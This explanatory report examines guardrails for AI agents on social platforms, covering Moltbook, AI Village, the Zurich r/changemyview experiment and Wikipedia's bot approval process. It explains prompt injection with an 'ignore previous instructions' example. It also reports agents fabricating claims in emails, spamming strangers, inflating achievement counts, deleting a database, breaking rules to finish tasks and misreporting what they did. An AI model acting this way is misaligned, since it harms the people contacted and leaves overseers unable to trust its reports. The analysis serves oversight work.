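# Safety guardrails for AI agents on social platforms: what organisers can require and monitor

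## How AI agents act on social platforms and who can set limits

An AI agent is a language model connected to tools. It chooses and carries out a series of actions with little or no human input between them. The model only takes in text (and often images) and produces text, some of which a surrounding program treats as commands. *What the Moltbook experiment is teaching us about AI* (Cohney, 2026) describes a cycle in which the model writes a command and the computer runs it and pastes the result back into the conversation. The model then handles that result as if the user had typed it and writes the next command, until the task is complete. Commands can edit documents, publish posts or send emails, so anyone able to run such a program can add a participant to a social platform.

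Ordinary users as well as programmers now run agents. Meta's assistant Muse passed 500,000 users in its first week, according to The Indian Express' *What a group of AI agents talked about*.

Several parties have some control over what an agent does. The owner is the person or organisation that sets up a particular agent and gives it accounts, tools and instructions. An organiser sets the conditions under which agents act, and can be either an experiment organiser, who runs the agents, or a platform operator, who hosts them. The host community is the existing users and moderators of a site where an agent takes part.

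### Moltbook and AI Village

Moltbook is a Reddit-style forum where agents post, comment and vote in topic communities called submolts, and people can only watch. Matt Schlicht launched it on 28 January 2026, and Meta confirmed on 10 March that it had bought the site, according to TechRadar's *Everything you need to know about Moltbook*. Most of its agents run on OpenClaw, an open-source program by Peter Steinberger, formerly called Clawdbot and Moltbot. OpenClaw runs on the owner's machine, where it can reach files and messaging apps directly, according to The Independent's *Security concerns and skepticism are bursting the bubble of Moltbook*.

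Far fewer agents write on Moltbook than are registered there. On 1 October 2026 the site reported 2.92 million registered agents, of which only 214,000, or 7.3%, had a verified link to a human, according to *Quem decide o que a IA publica?* (2026), an analysis by the Brazilian magazine Exame. The number of registrations has barely changed since the sale, when the site claimed about 2.8 million. It was never a good measure of size, because agents can register in bulk; one security researcher told The Independent of having used an agent to register a million accounts. *Collective Behavior of AI Agents* (De Marzo, Marin and Garcia, 2026) found about 185,000 active agents behind more than 4 million posts and 19 million comments. *Do Recommendation Algorithms Work When Users Are LLM Agents?* (Li, Han and Zhang, 2026) counted 175,021 agents that wrote something in the first ten weeks, and fewer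 than half of those had posted or commented five times.

Activity has since become very concentrated. In Exame's sample, ten accounts wrote 52% of the posts between June and September, compared with 6% for the top ten during the site's viral phase. Posts that mentioned consciousness or existence fell from 5.4% to 1.1% of the sample, while posts about agent engineering rose from 15.7% to 27.6%. These shares are rough because the sample covers four fixed times of day and posts were sorted by keyword, but the drop in variety is too large to be an artefact of these methods.

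AI Village, a public experiment by the non-profit Sage, has run every weekday since 1 April 2025. Each agent has its own Linux computer, a Google account with email and a GitHub account for its code, and the agents talk in a group chat. The organisers post a goal, usually a new one each week, such as organising a park cleanup or competing to sell merchandise. Binksmith's *How the AI Village works* reports over 15 agents running four hours a day by June 2026, at a cost of around $10,000 a month. Kozobarich's *What To Expect When You're Expecting (A World of Multi-Agent Systems)* (2026) reports 27 agents running eight hours a day, up from four agents and two hours at the start.

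Moltbook and AI Village divide control in nearly opposite ways. One company hosts Moltbook's agents, which thousands of strangers have set up, whereas a single organisation sets up all of AI Village's agents and sends them onto other people's platforms.

### What happens in a session

An agent's session starts when a message arrives or a timer goes off. OpenClaw's standard set-up schedules one check every 30 minutes, according to its *Heartbeat migration*, and Moltbook's instructions to agents suggest the same interval. Earlier versions of OpenClaw used a special timer, the "heartbeat", which had the agent work through a checklist in HEARTBEAT.md. The current version uses an ordinary scheduled job and no longer reads that file. Much of the published advice on OpenClaw predates the change. If an owner follows it and writes limits into a new HEARTBEAT.md, those limits will have no effect.

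Next the software assembles the prompt, the full input the model uses to choose an action. OpenClaw's *System prompt* lists a guide to the available tools, a short safety reminder, and then several text files the owner can edit. AGENTS.md is meant for operating instructions, SOUL.md for persona, tone and boundaries, and USER.md for a profile of the owner. MEMORY.md holds a summary of what the agent has kept from earlier sessions.

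Whether a rule reaches the model depends on which file it is in and where it appears in that file. The software cuts off any file beyond a set length (12,000 characters by default), so the model does not receive rules past that point unless it opens the file itself. Sub-agents, which a main agent starts to handle part of a job, receive only AGENTS.md and a file of notes on tools, so they do not receive any boundary the owner wrote in SOUL.md.

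The AI Village prompt is simpler. It contains basic information from the organisers, the agent's memory (notes it keeps between sessions), and then the latest chat messages and actions. After every 40 actions, the software encourages the agent to write down whatever it wants to keep, and a new session starts from those notes. Agents lose some information this way. Binksmith mentions agents that stop noting that they have a Twitter account and never tweet again. A rule that an organiser mentions once in the chat can presumably be lost just as easily, which is a reason to put standing rules in the fixed part of the prompt.

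*Behavioral Determinants of Deployed AI Agents in Social Networks* (Wilson, Dang and colleagues, 2026) includes the full routine given to thirteen OpenClaw agents on Moltbook. About every 20 minutes, an agent started a session by checking its notifications and replying to comments on its own posts. It then fetched the 25 newest posts and commented on three. After each comment, it checked whether Moltbook required proof that a machine was writing. If so, it had five minutes to solve an arithmetic problem disguised with stray symbols. It also upvoted what it "genuinely" found interesting, followed agents it had upvoted several times, wrote a post if it had something to say, and saved the time of the visit to a memory file. Each agent ran about 400 sessions in a week.

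All of this went through an application programming interface (API), a set of web addresses that accept requests from programs in a fixed form. To publish on Moltbook, a program sends a title, a text and the name of a community. Cohney points out that a person could type the same request by hand. Most AI Village agents work through the screen instead. The model replies with, say, the coordinates of a button. The server clicks there and sends the model a new screenshot, and the loop repeats. An agent that works this way can use almost any site built for people, and its visits look much like a person's.

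Nobody approves each comment in a routine like this, but the owner still has a great deal of influence over it. When Wilson and colleagues changed only SOUL.md, the average length of a post or comment ranged from 9 to 261 words. Changing only the model gave averages from 96 to 216 words, and changing only the operating rules in AGENTS.md gave 66 to 93. They ran one agent per setting for one week and measured style and range of topics, not obedience, so the exact numbers deserve little weight. Still, the results suggest that cautious wording may not restrain an agent. An agent with instructions to check every action for accuracy and safety, and with no memory between sessions, was active in eleven communities, more than any of the other twelve agents.

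### Prompt injection

Reading is also when an agent is most exposed to attack. In prompt injection, an agent reads text from an outside source as data but treats it as an instruction. *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, by David C for Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, gives the example of a recruiter who uses a model to score CVs. A candidate hides a line in their CV telling the model to ignore its previous instructions and approve the application, and the model may comply.

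The weakness arises because a language model receives the owner's instructions and the stranger's text as one stream and predicts what should come next. A database can keep commands separate from data, which is how programmers fixed SQL injection, an older attack that looks similar. Developers can mark the outside text or train the model not to follow instructions in it, and both help. But David C thinks a complete fix may never come, and advises designers to restrict what the system can do if an attack succeeds.

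On Moltbook, nearly everything an agent reads comes from strangers. An agent that fetches 25 posts every half hour takes in up to 1,200 a day. OpenClaw's *Prompt injection* cites a public contest with 272,000 attacks on agents, in which attacks succeeded 0.5% of the time against Claude Opus 4.5 and 8.5% of the time against Gemini 2.5 Pro, both models from 2025. It also cites success rates above 80% against leading defences once human attackers adapt to them. The low rates are encouraging for an agent that meets an occasional crude attack, but much less so where an attacker can post as often as he likes and watch how agents respond.

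### Who can see and change what

Each party in the table has a different view of the same agent. One organisation can hold several positions at once. In AI Village, for example, Sage is both owner and experiment organiser, while Google and GitHub operate platforms that the agents use.

| Party | What it can see | What it can change |
|---|---|---|
| Model developer | Prompts and replies that pass through its own service; nothing when an owner runs a downloadable model locally | The model's training, filters on the service, and whether the model remains available |
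| Owner | Configuration files, memory, session records and the agent's accounts | Instructions, choice of model, schedule, tools and permissions; can switch the agent off |
| Experiment organiser | Transcripts, memory, the agents' chat and their computers | Goals, prompts, tools, running hours and approvals; can pause or retire an agent |
| Platform operator | Accounts, requests, posts, votes and messages on its own site | Registration, posting limits, ranking, removal of posts and suspension of accounts |
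| Host community | Public posts and profiles | Local rules, votes, moderators' decisions and complaints to the operator |

In practice, the widest gap is between the experiment organiser and the platform operator. If an AI Village agent sends a strange email, Sage can check the transcript, which records what the agent read, wrote and did, including any written reasoning that was saved. Sage can then take away the tool the agent used. Meta has no such record for an agent on Moltbook. Li and colleagues note that the owner's configuration files are on a private machine that Moltbook cannot access. They also found no feasible way to log which posts an agent had been shown, so they had to work from what it wrote. Meta could record which posts its servers sent out, but that would still leave out the rest of the prompt.

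Exame's analysis illustrates how much an outsider can learn about how an account is run. Three of the accounts it examined posted very regularly, about every three minutes. This is strong evidence that they used a timer, but it doesn't indicate who chose the subjects. The magazine also found 651 comments that seemed to contain leaked instructions or drafts, some of which opened with a remark that the user wanted a short and genuine comment. Platform operators see an agent's prompt only when it leaks like this.

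An experiment organiser has more control, but it is far from complete. Binksmith says the AI Village agents produce so much that the team never looks into or notices a great deal of it. Taking a tool from one agent may also restrict it less than it seems to when the agent works in a group. DeepSeek-V3.2, which cannot process images, has only a command line in the Village, and it sometimes asks other agents to do tasks that need a screen. An organiser working on someone else's platform controls only its own agents. Wilson and colleagues could set every file for their thirteen agents but had no say over the thousands of others whose posts those agents read.

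### Four kinds of guardrail

A guardrail is any measure meant to keep an agent's behaviour within bounds.

- A **written rule** is an instruction in the agent's prompt or configuration files, and it works only if the model follows it.
- A **permission** is a technical setting that decides what an agent is able to read, send, change or spend; an approval step, where an action waits until a person allows or refuses it, belongs here when the software enforces the wait.
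- A **limit** restricts how much an agent can do, most often as a rate limit, a cap on how many actions an account may take in a given time.
- **Monitoring** means recording what agents do and reviewing the record, whether by a person or by another program.

Organisers usually combine limits they can enforce with rules that agents are expected to follow. When the investor Dorothy Chang opened a chatroom for 14 agents whose owners were at dinner together, she limited the chat to 30 minutes and set rules against posting links or sharing anything without the owner's permission, The Indian Express reports. A host can enforce a time limit even if the agents ignore it, but has no way to check what each owner has cleared for sharing, so that rule depends on each agent's compliance.

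A written rule can easily be mistaken for a technical block. AI Village's organisers added an approval tool for contact with people outside the Village after agents kept overestimating how welcome their messages would be. The organisers tell agents to submit the recipient and the content before they contact real people or post on sites meant for humans. If approval is refused, the software prompts the agent not to go ahead. Replies to people who wrote first, and messages to AIs outside the Village, need no approval. Binksmith mentions no block on the email account itself, so on this description the refusal is a written rule. Wilson and colleagues used a technical block for a narrower purpose. They denied their agents write access to SOUL.md so that no agent could rewrite its own persona.

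OpenClaw's developers call the safety text in their system prompt "advisory". For firm enforcement, they direct owners to tool restrictions, command approval, lists of permitted channels and sandboxing, which confines the agent's commands to a sealed-off part of the machine. Sandboxing is off unless the owner turns it on.

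## Why written instructions alone do not hold

An agent with written rules can still cause harm by breaking a rule (a breach) or by acting badly where nobody has written one (a gap). Even an agent that obeyed every line of its prompt would run into gaps, so adding more lines is not enough. The emails that AI Village's agents sent in late 2025 involved both breaches and gaps, and the gaps caused more of the harm.

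### The AI Village emails

In autumn 2025 the organisers asked the agents to reduce global poverty as much as they could. Claude Opus 4.1 built a web tool for checking whether someone qualifies for benefits, and four Claude agents began promoting it to charities. For another goal, creating a popular daily puzzle game, they wrote to game journalists and podcast hosts. AI Village's *What Do We Tell the Humans?* (Shoshannah Tekofsky, November 2025) reports that they tried to send about 300 emails in two weeks. Most contained factual errors or fabrications. The agents had also made up most of the addresses, so only a few dozen emails reached a person.

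The errors grew as the agents repeated them. One charity, Heifer International, replied with two separate rejections. Claude Sonnet 4.5 told the other agents that Heifer had declined but had also "validated" the tool, and called this social proof. Dozens of emails later, Opus 4.1 was writing that Heifer was deploying the tool globally. Opus 4.1's memory held both the rejection it had received and Sonnet's claim. The puzzle emails did not begin with a false claim like this, yet after five to ten messages most of the Claude agents were inventing things in them too, including testimonials from teachers. Gemini 2.5 Pro sent seven emails in the same period, all accurate. That suggests the choice of model matters, though Gemini had much less opportunity to drift because it sent so few emails.

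The organisers had no rule against unsolicited email at that point, and they did not add one before the next goal that invited it. On 22 December they asked ten agents to "do random acts of kindness". The opening message, which AI Digest's *Do random acts of kindness!* (2025) reproduces, called for as many acts as possible, towards a variety of people. Each act would count only if the agent got confirmation that the person appreciated it. The message set no limit on contacting strangers. Most of the effort went into thank-you emails: Claude Haiku 4.5 sent 24 on the first day and Claude Opus 4.5 sent 11. By Christmas Day the agents had counted 157 acts. (The daily counts come from a summary that Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrote, so they may contain mistakes.)

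One of the emails went to Rob Pike, a co-creator of the Go programming language. Willison (2025), in *How Rob Pike got spammed with an AI slop “act of kindness”*, used the logs behind the project's public replay page to reconstruct how it was sent. At 18:37 UTC on Christmas Day, Opus 4.5 reported that it had found Pike's address in the raw record of a code change on GitHub. Over its next sessions, it wrote a subject line and six paragraphs of praise. By 18:43 it had sent the email without anyone reviewing it, and had checked that the Sent folder had gone from 58 messages to 59.

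Pike wrote on Bluesky that he couldn't remember the last time he was this angry. Guido van Rossum, the creator of Python, had received an email the same morning and answered "Stop." Another developer, Dan Abramov, replied that spamming people was not a kindness and asked the agent to confirm that it had raised the matter with the whole village.

The instructions had a gap, because no rule prohibited the agents from contacting these people. The agents also breached the instructions in how they counted their acts. The organisers had asked for evidence that people appreciated the acts, but the agents used an elaborate procedure to prove only that each email had been sent. According to the AI Digest summary, they had counted 157 acts when they had one confirmed positive response, from a chair-caning business. Full compliance would have made the count accurate, but it would not have stopped the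 emails, and the agents might have sent more to ask whether people had liked the first ones.

On 26 December the organisers tried their first remedy, telling the agents in the prompt and in the chat not to email anyone who had not contacted them first. The agents stopped sending these emails, but they had already begun preparing contributions to other people's GitHub projects as a replacement. The organisers had to add a second rule 37 minutes after the first, forbidding the agents to propose code changes or comment there. The first rule covered only email, but the problem was unwanted contact through any channel. Both rules seem to have held for the rest of that day, which is encouraging but a very short test. The organisers introduced the approval tool for outreach later.

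Willison first thought the prompt was a poor remedy because the organisers could have disabled the email accounts. He then noticed that an agent with an open browser could sign up for free webmail elsewhere, so some written instruction was still needed.

The accountancy body ICAEW describes a case in which a coding agent, Cursor running on a Claude model, deleted the database of PocketOS, a car-rental software company, in nine seconds. When the founder asked why, the agent quoted a rule against destructive git commands and wrote that it had violated every principle it was given. Git tracks versions of code, so the rule as quoted may not have covered the database. An agent's confession is also generated text and may be wrong, so an organiser who wants to know whether a broken rule or a missing one caused the damage should check the rules and the transcript.

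### Cautious rules on Moltbook

In the Columbia University experiment of May 2026, Wilson and colleagues ran thirteen agents on Moltbook and directly tested the effect of written instructions to be cautious. Four of the agents differed from a default control agent only in their operating rules and memory.

All four agents used Gemini 2.5 Flash. Maverick and Drifter had "full autonomy" to post, join communities and make their best call when unsure. Sentinel and Ghost had instructions to be cautious. Before posting, they were to ask themselves whether the post was necessary, accurate and safe, and to post nothing if any answer was "no" or "uncertain". They were also to prefer short responses and not to join new communities "without careful consideration". Only Maverick and Sentinel kept their memory between sessions.

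| Agent | Written rules | Memory | Communities | Average words per post or comment | Questions per 100 sentences |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maverick | Act freely | Kept | 8 | 89 | 18.6 |
| Drifter | Act freely | None | 5 | 66 | 5.1 |
| Sentinel | Be cautious | Kept | 4 | 85 | 5.0 |
| Ghost | Be cautious | None | 11 | 93 | 5.3 |
| Control | Default | Kept | 8 | 92 | 7.8 |

Sentinel and Ghost were given the same cautious text, but Sentinel took part in 4 communities and Ghost in 11, the lowest and highest figures in the table. Ghost also wrote the longest posts and comments, although it was supposed to keep them short. Wilson and colleagues suggest that an agent without memory forms no habit of returning to the same places. That would fit Ghost and Sentinel, but Drifter also had no memory and visited fewer communities than Maverick. There was only one agent per condition, so much of this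 could be chance.

The instructions also conflicted. The routine that all thirteen agents shared required them to comment on three posts in every session, but Sentinel and Ghost also had instructions not to engage when uncertain. OpenClaw's default AGENTS.md, which every agent had in some form, lists public posts among the things to ask about first, yet all thirteen posted publicly all week. The owner's schedule could fairly be read as permission. Still, a scheduled task can in practice override the cautious wording that an owner relies on in the default file.

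The figures do not show whether the cautious agents complied, because Wilson and colleagues did not check whether the agents asked themselves the three questions or whether any post did damage. Ghost's eleven communities may not have broken the rule, which allowed new communities after careful consideration. A list of posts does not show how carefully an agent considered creating one.

### How well current models keep to rules

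Benchmarks test compliance more directly, and they show that a model becomes less reliable as the list of rules grows. Eliav (2026), in *Prompt Design at Scale*, asked five models to write short essays under 10 to 160 rules that a program could check, such as words to include or avoid. Claude Sonnet 5 kept every rule in 94% of essays with 10 rules, 75% with 20, 24% with 40 and none with 80. If the model had broken rules independently and at the same rate as in the 10-rule essays, about 77% of the 40-rule essays would have been perfect (0.938 to the fourth power). The drop to 24% is too large to be explained only by the model having more rules to break, so it must also have kept each rule less reliably as the list grew.

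The number of rules a model can follow at once depends heavily on the kind of rule. *Large Language Models Can Follow Instructions, But Not Many at Once* (2026) included harder rules about structure, and the strongest of its 15 models met every rule less than half the time once there were seven. Frontier models cope better when each rule applies to only one section of a document. *LIFT* (2026) reports that GPT-5.5 lost 1.5% with each step up in the density of rules, while the much smaller GPT-5 nano lost 5.5%. But that robustness did not help on tasks without sections, and an agent's standing rules are more like the rules in those tasks, since they apply to everything it does.

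Long tasks under long rulebooks are closer to what agents do. *HANDBOOK.md* (Panavas, Minus and colleagues, 2026) placed agents in simulated companies with email, chat and calendars, and gave them routine office work under handbooks of 20 to 124 pages. The best of 30 model configurations, using Claude Fable 5, met every requirement in 36.2% of trials, and most frontier configurations managed fewer than 25%. The marking was strict, since each task had about 13 requirements, and forgiving one miss roughly doubled the leaders' scores. Agents repeatedly followed plausible requests from people without the authority to make them, or carried out required checks and then acted against the results. They also lost track of details in the rules and reported compliance they had not achieved.

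When a rule stands between an agent and its goal, forgetting is not the main reason the agent breaks it. *Unfinished-Bench* (Lee, Hwang and colleagues, 2026) tested 12 open models in 97 office scenarios where an agent could finish the job only by breaking a rule, such as by messaging contacts marked "do not contact". The rule appeared either in an internal document or in the user's instruction. Some runs also included an instruction to complete the task and automatic reminders to continue.

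| Where the rule was | Runs with a breach | With pressure to finish |
|---|---|---|
| In the user's instruction | 4.7% | 8.5% |
| In an internal document | 32.2% | 43.6% |

When agents were under pressure to finish, 98.3% of their breaches of document rules came after the rule had appeared on their screen. Lee and colleagues examined a sample more closely and found that the agent had written the rule down before breaking it in 89% of cases. Agents usually justified the breach by citing the user's goal. AI Village created similar pressure when it asked for as many acts of kindness as possible, with no opposing rule.

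Models varied widely around these averages. Without added pressure, six of the models broke document rules in at least half of runs, and the other six did so in about 6% or fewer. Owners may therefore gain more by changing the model than by rewording the rule, although Lee and colleagues tested no proprietary models. Agents' reports of their own actions were also unreliable. In one run, gpt-oss-120b published a status update without the required sign-off, notifying 6,412 email subscribers, but its final report listed the update as still a draft.

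Agents can also stop following some rules as a session goes on. Gamage (2026), in *Omission Constraints Decay While Commission Constraints Persist in Long-Context LLM Agents*, gave models both prohibitions and requirements at the start of a software-debugging conversation. Mistral Large 3 obeyed a ban on bullet points in 73% of trials at turn 5 and 33% at turn 16, but included a required incident number every time. The test used only formatting rules, so it is only a guess that the same happens with more important ones. If it does, an owner who sees an agent still signing its posts correctly could wrongly assume that it is still obeying its bans.

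Gemma 4 31B rarely broke Gamage's prohibitions at any length. But in Lee and colleagues' scenarios, the same model broke document rules in 66% of runs, even without added pressure. Keeping a harmless formatting rule for a long time is evidently a poor predictor of what a model will do when a rule prevents it from finishing its task.

Conversation length itself has a less consistent effect. *ComplexIF* (Xu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) found no difference between conversations of 4 and 10 turns. *SEQUOR* (2026) used longer conversations and found that accuracy fell as they grew, even with a single rule to follow.

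A rule can also drop out of the prompt. When a session becomes too long, the software replaces older material with a summary, which may omit the rule. Chen (2026), in *Governance Decay*, tested this on seven models with rules such as a ban on emailing anyone outside the company. Before summarising, the agents never broke the rules. After one round of summarising, they broke them in 30% of runs, but never in runs where the summary had kept the rule. Chen made the summaries deliberately short, so the 30% is probably on the high side. Rules in the system message, the fixed part of the prompt, survived in every case, which is another reason to put standing rules there.

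Finally, rules can conflict without their author noticing. In *Markdown Is Not a Firewall*, Dhuri (2026) gave four coding agents a rules file of only 278 words. One rule was to do exactly what the task asked, and another was to add a particular safeguard against duplicate requests, which the tasks did not ask for. Dhuri had not planned this conflict. Three agents followed the task. The fourth, Codex CLI, obeyed the second rule and added the safeguard. Its score on hidden tests fell from 99.0% to 67.7% because the tests gave priority to the first rule.

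### From one session to four hundred

A compliance rate that sounds high can still make a breach almost certain over a week. If an agent keeps a rule in any one session with probability p, and sessions are independent, the chance of at least one breach in n sessions is 1 − pⁿ. For the 400 sessions that each of Wilson and colleagues' agents ran:

- at 99% compliance, 1 − 0.99⁴⁰⁰ is about 98%, with four breaches expected on average;
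- at 99.9% compliance, 1 − 0.999⁴⁰⁰ is about 33%, with 0.4 expected.

To bring the chance of at least one breach in a week below 5%, an agent running 400 sessions a week would need to keep the rule in about 99.987% of sessions, or break it once in roughly 7,800. The risk rises with the number of agents. Thirteen such agents, each keeping the rule in 99.9% of sessions, would run 5,200 sessions between them in a week, and the chance of at least one breach would exceed 99%.

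None of the benchmarks gives a rate per session on a social platform, so the 99% is an illustration, though not an unfairly low one. GLM 5.3, the most compliant model in Lee and colleagues' test, broke document rules in 1.0% of runs under pressure to finish. Each of those runs forced a conflict between rule and goal. Most forum sessions would not, so GLM 5.3 should break rules in a smaller share of them. But most of the other models did far worse when the two conflicted.

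Treating breaches as independent is a simplification, because they cluster. *Do They Do as They Are Told?* (2026) compared 2,053 instructions in coding agents' rules files with the agents' changes. The agents always followed 54.4% of the instructions, never followed 37.3%, and sometimes followed the remaining 8.3%. Memory also causes clustering, as when the Claude agents kept repeating the false claim about Heifer. A summary that drops a rule has the same effect, because the rule stays missing afterwards. Agents that share a model are also likely to share its weaknesses.

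Clustering changes the chance that an owner sees any breach, but not the average number of breaches. If one agent in a hundred broke the rule in every session and the rest never did, the overall compliance rate would still be 99%. Over 400 sessions, an owner with one agent would then have a 1% chance of any breach, compared with 98% if breaches were independent, but the owner of the faulty agent would have 400 breaches. The average is four per agent in both cases.

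A trial of 30 sessions will quickly expose a rule that the agent never follows, provided that the situation comes up and somebody checks. But it has only about a 26% chance of catching a failure that has an independent 1% chance of occurring in each session. A clean trial is therefore weak evidence that rare breaches won't happen. Where even one breach would be serious, the agent should not be able to commit it.

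### What written rules are still good for

Written rules have a large effect while they are in the model's context. In Chen's scenarios, agents took the prohibited action in 47% of runs without a rule and in none with the rule in context. Organisers can also change written rules quickly, as the organisers of AI Village did on 26 December. Written rules can also cover conduct that permission settings can't. A setting can stop an agent from sending email, but it can't block only the emails that are untruthful or unwelcome.

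Rules work best when someone could count whether the agent had followed them. *Faithful Where It Can Be Checked* (2026) audited an agent that helped people reflect on their own thinking, across two studies with different prompts. When the rules on length changed, the share of turns within two sentences went from 24% to 72%. The agent also had instructions not to be overly agreeable, and it still validated the user in 52% of turns. Stronger wording may have helped a little, as the figure had been 84% under a milder version, but the participants differed as well. On Moltbook, one of Wilson and colleagues' personality files told an agent never to ask questions, and in a week it asked none. (The agent running GPT 5.4 asked none either, without any such rule.)

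An organiser can often replace a vague rule with a specific, measurable one. "Do not join new communities without careful consideration" could become "post only in these three communities". "Add genuine value" could become "write at most three comments per session and start no new threads". The AI Village rule could have covered every channel from the start: "do not contact anyone who has not contacted you first, whether by email, comment, direct message or code contribution". A few such rules, in the fixed part of the prompt, are also easy to check against the transcript.

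## Getting permission from host communities and the people contacted

At Christmas 2025, AI Village's agents sent thank-you emails that nobody had asked for, and better wording would not have solved that problem. An organiser has to find out whether an agent is welcome before deciding how it should behave, and three parties can refuse it.

The platform operator decides, through its terms and developer rules, whether automated accounts may exist on the site and what they may do. The host community has its own rules, and its moderators can turn away an account that the platform allows. Each person decides whether to be contacted. None of them can consent for the others, so a forum that allows bots cannot agree to private messages on behalf of a member who doesn't want them.

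Not every place has all three. Email has no host community, so permission depends on the recipient. Moltbook exists for agents, so the operator and the other participants already expect them. The difficult cases are communities that people built for each other.

### The Zurich experiment on r/changemyview

On r/changemyview, a Reddit forum (subreddit), people post an opinion they hold and invite others to argue against it. From November 2024 to March 2025, a University of Zurich team used the forum to test how persuasive language models are. *Unauthorized Experiment on CMV Involving AI-generated Comments* (Willison, 2025) reports that the team posted from dozens of accounts. 404 Media's *Researchers Secretly Ran a Massive, Unauthorized AI Persuasion Experiment on Reddit Users* puts the total at more than a thousand comments.

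A model wrote the comments, and the researchers read each one before posting it to make sure it was not harmful. They did not tell users that a machine had written the comments. Some accounts were presented as belonging to a rape victim, a trauma counsellor or a Black man opposed to Black Lives Matter.

The team did not have consent from Reddit, the subreddit or the people it contacted. A moderator told Retraction Watch that the invented identities broke Reddit's rule against misleading impersonation (*Experiment using AI-generated posts on Reddit draws fire for ethics concerns*, 2025). The subreddit bans AI-generated comments, and the researchers admitted breaking that rule. The people they argued with did not know they were in a study.

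The university's ethics board had approved the use of arguments based on values, according to Pursuit's *We can’t tell if we’re being persuaded by a person*. The researchers then switched to replies tailored to each user's guessed age, race, gender, politics and location, without seeking approval for the change. The profiling drew the attention of a data protection official, who told Swissinfo that it was unclear whether the university or individual researchers had run the study.

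The ethics committee had considered the study "exceptionally challenging" and advised the researchers to inform participants as much as possible and comply fully with Reddit's rules, a university spokesperson told NBC Miami. The advice was not legally binding, and the researchers did not follow it, Retraction Watch later reported. Ethics approval therefore gives an organiser little assurance unless the researchers run the study the committee reviewed and meet its conditions.

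Before telling their community about the experiment on 26 April 2025, the moderators complained to the university and asked it to block publication. The university gave the principal investigator a formal warning but said that publication was outside its control. It also argued that the risks were minimal and the insights too important to suppress. Reddit then announced formal legal demands against the researchers. 404 Media's *Reddit Issuing Formal Legal Demands Against Researchers Who Conducted Secret AI Experiment* reports that within days the researchers had decided not to publish, and that the ethics committee planned stricter reviews, which would include coordinating with online communities before an experiment.

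The researchers defended the secrecy by saying that disclosure would have made the study unfeasible and that the topic was important enough to justify breaking the rules. They are partly right about disclosure, because people who know that a model is arguing with them may well respond differently, so a label on every comment would have changed what the study measured. But the researchers could have told the moderators about the study without telling every user. The moderators have taken part in other studies and told Retraction Watch they are happy to help researchers who approach them first. They might have refused this one, but that was a poor reason not to ask them, and researchers who expect a refusal should consider changing the design.

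A moderator's agreement would still have left out the individuals. The Geneva bioethicist Samia Hurst argues in Horizons' *The Reddit moderators rightfully think of themselves as protectors* (2025) that people who take part in a study are providing a service, so researchers must inform them of the risks even when those are low. Organisers who need some secrecy have a few ways to respect this, each with a cost:

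- They can ask members beforehand whether they would accept a general type of deception, without saying when it will happen. A reader commenting under Retraction Watch's article proposed this, borrowing from the ethicist Sissela Bok. Members who agree may become more suspicious, which would affect the results.
- They can recruit volunteers to a forum of their own. The same reader suspected that the Zurich team would have struggled to attract enough people, and thought this showed how much the study relied on other people's work in building a community.
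- They can work from old posts. OpenAI tested its models' persuasiveness on a downloaded copy of r/changemyview. That involves no unwitting participants, but it cannot show whether the person who wrote the original post would have changed their mind.

The university's view that the risks were minimal also leaves out harm to the community as a whole. Sarah Gilbert, who directs research at Cornell's Citizens and Technology Lab, asked whether members would still trust that they were not talking to bots, and whether the forum could work without that trust. The researchers could not have found this harm by checking each comment, because a comment that seems harmless may still damage trust once people learn that a bot wrote it.

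### Fundraising on the Effective Altruism Forum

AI Village's agents were open about being AIs when they posted on the Effective Altruism Forum in April 2026, but they still had trouble with the forum's rules. They were marking the Village's first anniversary by raising money for Doctors Without Borders (MSF) on the forum, which serves a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good. A comment by Claude Sonnet 4.6 (2026) opened by naming the model and the project, and asked readers to donate. Gemini 3.1 Pro (2026), whose account name carries the label "(bot)", followed in the same open thread with reports that the agents had raised $65 from two donors by day 367 of the project and $115 from three by day 371.

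Both of Gemini's updates have negative scores. Someone replied to the agents, asking them to read the forum's norms, especially the rules on spam and staying on topic. The person pointed out that the comments were promotional and had not made clear what MSF had to do with effective altruism. Claude had claimed a connection in its comment, citing "EA-aligned analysis" that ranked MSF's work among the best uses of donations, but it did not name or link to any such analysis.

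This was a minor nuisance. The agents posted a few comments in a thread meant for general discussion, and misled nobody about who was writing. But the forum objected to the content of the comments, which disclosing who wrote them did not address. A human fundraiser who posted the same text would probably have got a similar reply.

Approval from the agents' own organisers would not have been enough either. AI Village has an approval tool for outreach, but Sage cannot give permission on another forum's behalf. Whoever reviews a request should ask which of the forum's rules allows the post, as well as whether the text is accurate and polite.

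The EA Forum's latest AI policy, from 3 July 2026, has no procedure for admitting an agent with its own account, so an organiser would have to ask the moderators (EA Forum, 2026). All the policy's examples concern people who use a model as a writing aid. Software will label posts according to how much of the text a model seems to have written. It does not label comments, though the moderators would like people to disclose AI use there. Anyone who feeds popular posts to a model and publishes its replies to build a reputation faces a ban for spam.

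### Wikipedia's approval procedure

English Wikipedia does have a procedure, and it is the most developed model available. The site has allowed bots since 2002, on condition that a person supervises them. Wikipedia's bot policy, in its May 2024 wording, takes an applicant through five steps. (It calls the owner the "operator".)

1. **Application.** The owner creates a separate account, with a name that makes clear it is automated, and files a public request. The request states precisely what the bot will do, whether it runs without supervision, how often and how fast. It also links to discussions showing that editors want the task done.
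2. **Discussion.** Other editors comment and ask questions, along with members of the Bot Approvals Group, volunteers with technical experience whom the community has approved. The owner should be an editor in good standing who has done similar work, and the bot's user page must identify the owner prominently.
3. **Trial.** A member of the group normally allows a short trial. The owner reviews the edits and repairs any mistakes, and the group can extend the trial if problems appear.
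4. **Approval.** The group approves the bot for the stated task only. A completely new task usually needs a new request.
5. **Withdrawal.** Editors can ask for a re-examination, which may end in extra conditions or the loss of approval. Any administrator can block a bot that runs without approval or goes beyond it. Approval also lapses if both bot and owner are inactive for two years.

Limiting each approval to a single task is the part of the rule most worth copying. A similar rule would have required the Zurich researchers to apply again before tailoring replies to users' personal characteristics. The power to withdraw approval also matters, because a short trial can easily miss rare faults.

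Wikipedia's policy also encourages bot owners to post notices where more editors will see them, because agreement among a few people on a little-read discussion page has often led to controversy once the wider community noticed. Owners can do some testing without asking anyone, as long as the bot makes only a few edits on test pages or keeps to the owner's own user pages.

Wikipedia designed these rules for simple programs that make the same kind of edit many times. The policy generally forbids unsupervised bots from making changes that depend on context, such as correcting spelling. Writing an encyclopedia article takes far more judgement than correcting spelling, so Wikipedia would almost certainly reject an agent that applied to do it.

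### The agent that Wikipedia blocked

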